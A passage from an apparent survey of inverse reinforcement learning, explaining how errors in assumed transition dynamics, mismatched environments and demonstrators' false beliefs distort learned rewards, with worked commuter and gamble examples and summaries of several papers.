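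The error can also end up in another part of the reward. If the observer knows that choosing a road has a reward of 0 and that a clear bridge has a reward of -1, they will infer from the same wrong odds that a jam has a reward of -2 instead of -4.

### Small errors with large effects

The 2022 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that almost any error in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor can make the learned reward favour the wrong policy. It added that with a small error, the learned reward would presumably still rank policies similarly.

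*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the true ones, there can be no guarantee that the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true reward is below 0.5. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result holds for strictly optimal agents, for the per-action model and for causal-entropy IRL.

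The even-odds gamble, which a soft-optimal agent takes half the time, shows why. An observer who believes the chance of winning is 51% could explain this behaviour with a reward of 50 for winning and -52.04 for losing, which average to zero at those odds. At the true odds they average to -1.02, and an agent with this reward would gamble only 26% of the time. Multiplying the stakes by ten would multiply the error in the average by ten.

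This is a worst case, and it depends on extreme rewards. If the observer knows that all rewards in the gamble lie between -5 and 5, an error of one percentage point in the odds changes the average reward by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a similar way, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true reward.

A similar result holds for the discount factor, where an arbitrarily small error again rules out a guarantee. A wrong temperature does not rule one out, because it only rescales the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, reaches the same conclusions about transition probabilities and discounting.

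### Too little data on the dynamics

The simplest source of wrong probabilities is a small sample. After 20 mornings on the bridge, the observer's estimate of the chance of a jam has a standard error of about 0.07, which leads to a standard error of 0.18 in the reward for choosing the bridge. After 100 mornings, the standard error in the reward falls to 0.08.

Demonstrations contain few examples of actions that the demonstrator avoids, so they give a lopsided sample of the dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that the avoidance is also evidence about the dynamics. If a hiker keeps detouring around a forest, an observer who never sees anyone enter it can still infer that it is probably slow to cross.

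Their method maximises the sum of

log π(a|s) + log T(s'|s,a)

over all the observed steps. The usual procedure estimates T by counting transitions, then holds it fixed while fitting the reward to the actions. Joint estimation also adjusts T to make the actions more probable.

Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation of the reward and dynamics on a grid made from a satellite photograph. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, and the reward favoured the goal and bright squares such as roads. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than causal-entropy IRL, which estimated transition probabilities by counting, and its own estimates of those probabilities were more accurate. It also predicted behaviour better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second photograph.

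The reward had only two features, so it could not explain every detour, and the detours could therefore provide information about the terrain. The method allows the demonstrator's beliefs to differ from the real dynamics, but the researchers set the two equal in their tests. The results therefore support joint estimation when data are scarce, but they are not evidence that it works when the demonstrator is mistaken.

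### A demonstrator in a different environment

A self-driving car may learn from demonstrations in another car with different brakes. If it knew how the other car responds, it could infer the reward using that car's dynamics and then plan with its own. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics and uses its own both to infer the reward and to plan. The learner sees only how often the demonstrator visits each state, and looks for a policy that produces the same frequencies in its own environment.

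In the main example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The good action leads to a state worth 1 per step forever, and the bad one to a state worth -1. The demonstrator always takes the good action, but slips into the bad state 10% of the time. The learner never slips, so it can match the demonstrator's frequencies only by taking the bad action on 10% of runs. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected return from 9 to 7.2.

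Viano and colleagues prove a general limit on the loss, compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment:

loss ≤ γ R_max d / (1 - γ)².

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two environments' outcome probabilities are summed, and d is the largest sum. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. Since no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 with these rewards, the bound is nearly uninformative even for this modest mismatch. The bound is called tight because the loss in the example grows in proportion to d, but the loss grows more slowly with 1/(1 - γ) than the bound does.

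Sometimes the learner can't match the frequencies at all. A proposed test for this uses the rank of a matrix, but it doesn't check that probabilities are nonnegative. If the demonstrator never slips and the learner slips 10% of the time, the equations have a solution, but it gives the good action a probability of 1.11 and the bad one a probability of -0.11.

Their remedy adds an imaginary opponent during training. With probability 1 - α, the opponent takes control for a step and makes the worst available move. The player and the opponent together must match the demonstrator's frequencies, and the learner then uses the player's policy alone. In the example with the slipping demonstrator, α = 0.9 removes the loss. The opponent accounts for the 10% of outcomes that are bad, so the player can always take the good action. But the method's general guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary causal-entropy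 IRL, because it adds a penalty for the opponent's interference.

The experiments tested the robust method on four grid worlds with linear rewards and one with a nonlinear reward. The chance that a move would end in a random square ranged from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. As the demonstrator's environment became noisier, the ordinary method performed worse, while the robust method stayed close to the performance of a policy optimized for the true reward. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse because it was too cautious. It also outperformed a non-robust method in a world with continuous states.

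The main comparison shows results for the best of four values of α, but a learner could not identify that value without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 - α to half of a rough estimate of d. The tests measure policy quality, so they don't show that the method recovers a more accurate reward.

### A demonstrator with false beliefs

People choose according to what they expect to happen, which may differ from what does happen. The average of V(s') in a demonstrator's Q-function therefore uses the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. When those beliefs are wrong, an observer who uses the real dynamics will infer the wrong reward, and more data won't help.

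Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the bridge jams on three mornings in ten. The bridge then has a Q-value of -1.71, and the commuter takes it on 52% of mornings. An observer who uses the true odds of a jam expects 65%, and infers that the commuter dislikes choosing the bridge, with a reward penalty of 0.54.

If the observer doesn't know what the commuter believes, any belief can fit the commuter's observed choices, given a suitable reward. The table assumes the observer knows the rewards of the roads themselves. The last column gives the predicted share after the roadworks, when the commuter sees a sign that correctly gives the chance of a jam as 60%.

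| Believed chance of a jam | Inferred reward for choosing the bridge | Share before the roadworks | Predicted share after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -0.81 | 52% | 18% |
| 10% | -0.54 | 52% | 22% |
| 30% (true belief) | 0 | 52% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 52% | 46% |

In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy already left 10 numbers undetermined. Unknown beliefs add another 450, because each of the 50 state-action pairs has 10 outcome probabilities that sum to one, so nine of them are free.

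Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann pair a reward with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. They argue that for a human, the reasonable pairs are far more complex than the simplest pairs that fit the person's behaviour. They also warn that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that the person wanted to fail.

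A demonstrator may also have information that the observer lacks, such as a traffic report on the radio. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, warns that leaving out part of the state can mix beliefs and constraints into the learned reward. The algorithm won't necessarily flag this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when behaviour departs from the assumed model, the implied reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

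Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees for learning from several environments to mistaken demonstrators, provided a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A demonstrator who slightly misunderstands the goal can meet this condition, but one with false beliefs about the dynamics usually can't, because the reward that would explain the mistake changes with the environment.

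### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid the ambiguity by first watching people perform tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. Their algorithm searches for the beliefs about the dynamics that make the people's actions most probable, with a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. The observer then uses these beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

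One known task isn't enough to identify what a person believes about the dynamics. If the person is trying to reach a particular square, the observer can explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, since the same action can't lead straight to every target. The observer can also assume that the person expects an action to lead only to states that some real action could reach.

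In one simulation, a user on a grid of 49 squares confused the four direction buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more known tasks. Restricting the believed outcomes helped when the user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied across the grid.

Reddy and colleagues then tried to learn rewards from users who confused the buttons the same way everywhere. Causal-entropy IRL failed when it assumed the real dynamics but succeeded when it used the users' inferred beliefs about the dynamics. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

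Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game had nine possible landing sites and a known scoring rule. The players' actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. Software used this slower version to infer where each player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

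This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too slowly might play the same way, and would also benefit from help that reduced the average speed by 30%. The researchers note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

### A prior on how accurate the beliefs are

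Known rewards aren't always available. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume in advance how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. They estimate the reward and the believed dynamics T̂ together by maximising the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log T̂(s'|s,a).

The second term favours beliefs that agree with the transitions in the data, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, an observer can explain an action equally well by a high reward or by a falsely optimistic belief about where the action leads.

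They illustrated this on a grid of 25 squares where the demonstrator walks to one corner. With λ = 0.001, the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the corner, and the learned reward was high on squares far from it. With λ = 0.5 or 10, there were fewer such moves and the high rewards stayed near the corner.

A large λ determines the beliefs only where there are data. Elsewhere, the method chooses dynamics under which the learner's policy performs poorly, which discourages the learner from entering unfamiliar states. Wei and colleagues tested two algorithms on three simulated robots, with three sets of recorded transitions for each and ten expert trajectories. Their algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of the nine cases and came very close to the best in two more. These scores measure how well the robots moved in the original environment, so they don't show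 whether the rewards or the inferred beliefs were correct.

The best λ also depends on who gives the demonstrations. If a commuter expects too many jams, a large λ would force the estimate of what they believe to the true 10%, and the learned reward would again include a dislike of the bridge that they don't have. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

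### Other assumptions that can separate beliefs from rewards

Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, which reduces the problem to inferring a reward under known dynamics. Some have looked for weaker assumptions. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, An, Hu and Xiao showed in 2021 that in a task with a deadline, choices can reveal a person's beliefs if rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time. Without a deadline, their result also requires the person to have correct beliefs about one state variable.

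The survey describes similar results for competing firms. These results require accurate estimates of a firm's beliefs in at least two situations and a restriction on which variables can affect its rewards. One application found that Burger King had biased beliefs. Assuming its beliefs were correct made the effects of competition look substantially smaller than they were.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies single choices by people for whom information is costly. In the simplest version of its model, a researcher can infer the cost of information and one part of a person's preferences from their choices, whatever the person believes. Without knowing those beliefs, the researcher can recover only some features of the remaining preferences. If the researcher knows all the preferences, they can infer the person's beliefs from the choices, even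 if those beliefs are false.

An observer who makes no such assumption can still work out the range of actions possible across all the beliefs that fit the observed behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses this approach to predict how an AI system might act after its environment changes. For the four beliefs in the commuter's table, the predicted share of mornings on the bridge ranges from 18% to 46%.
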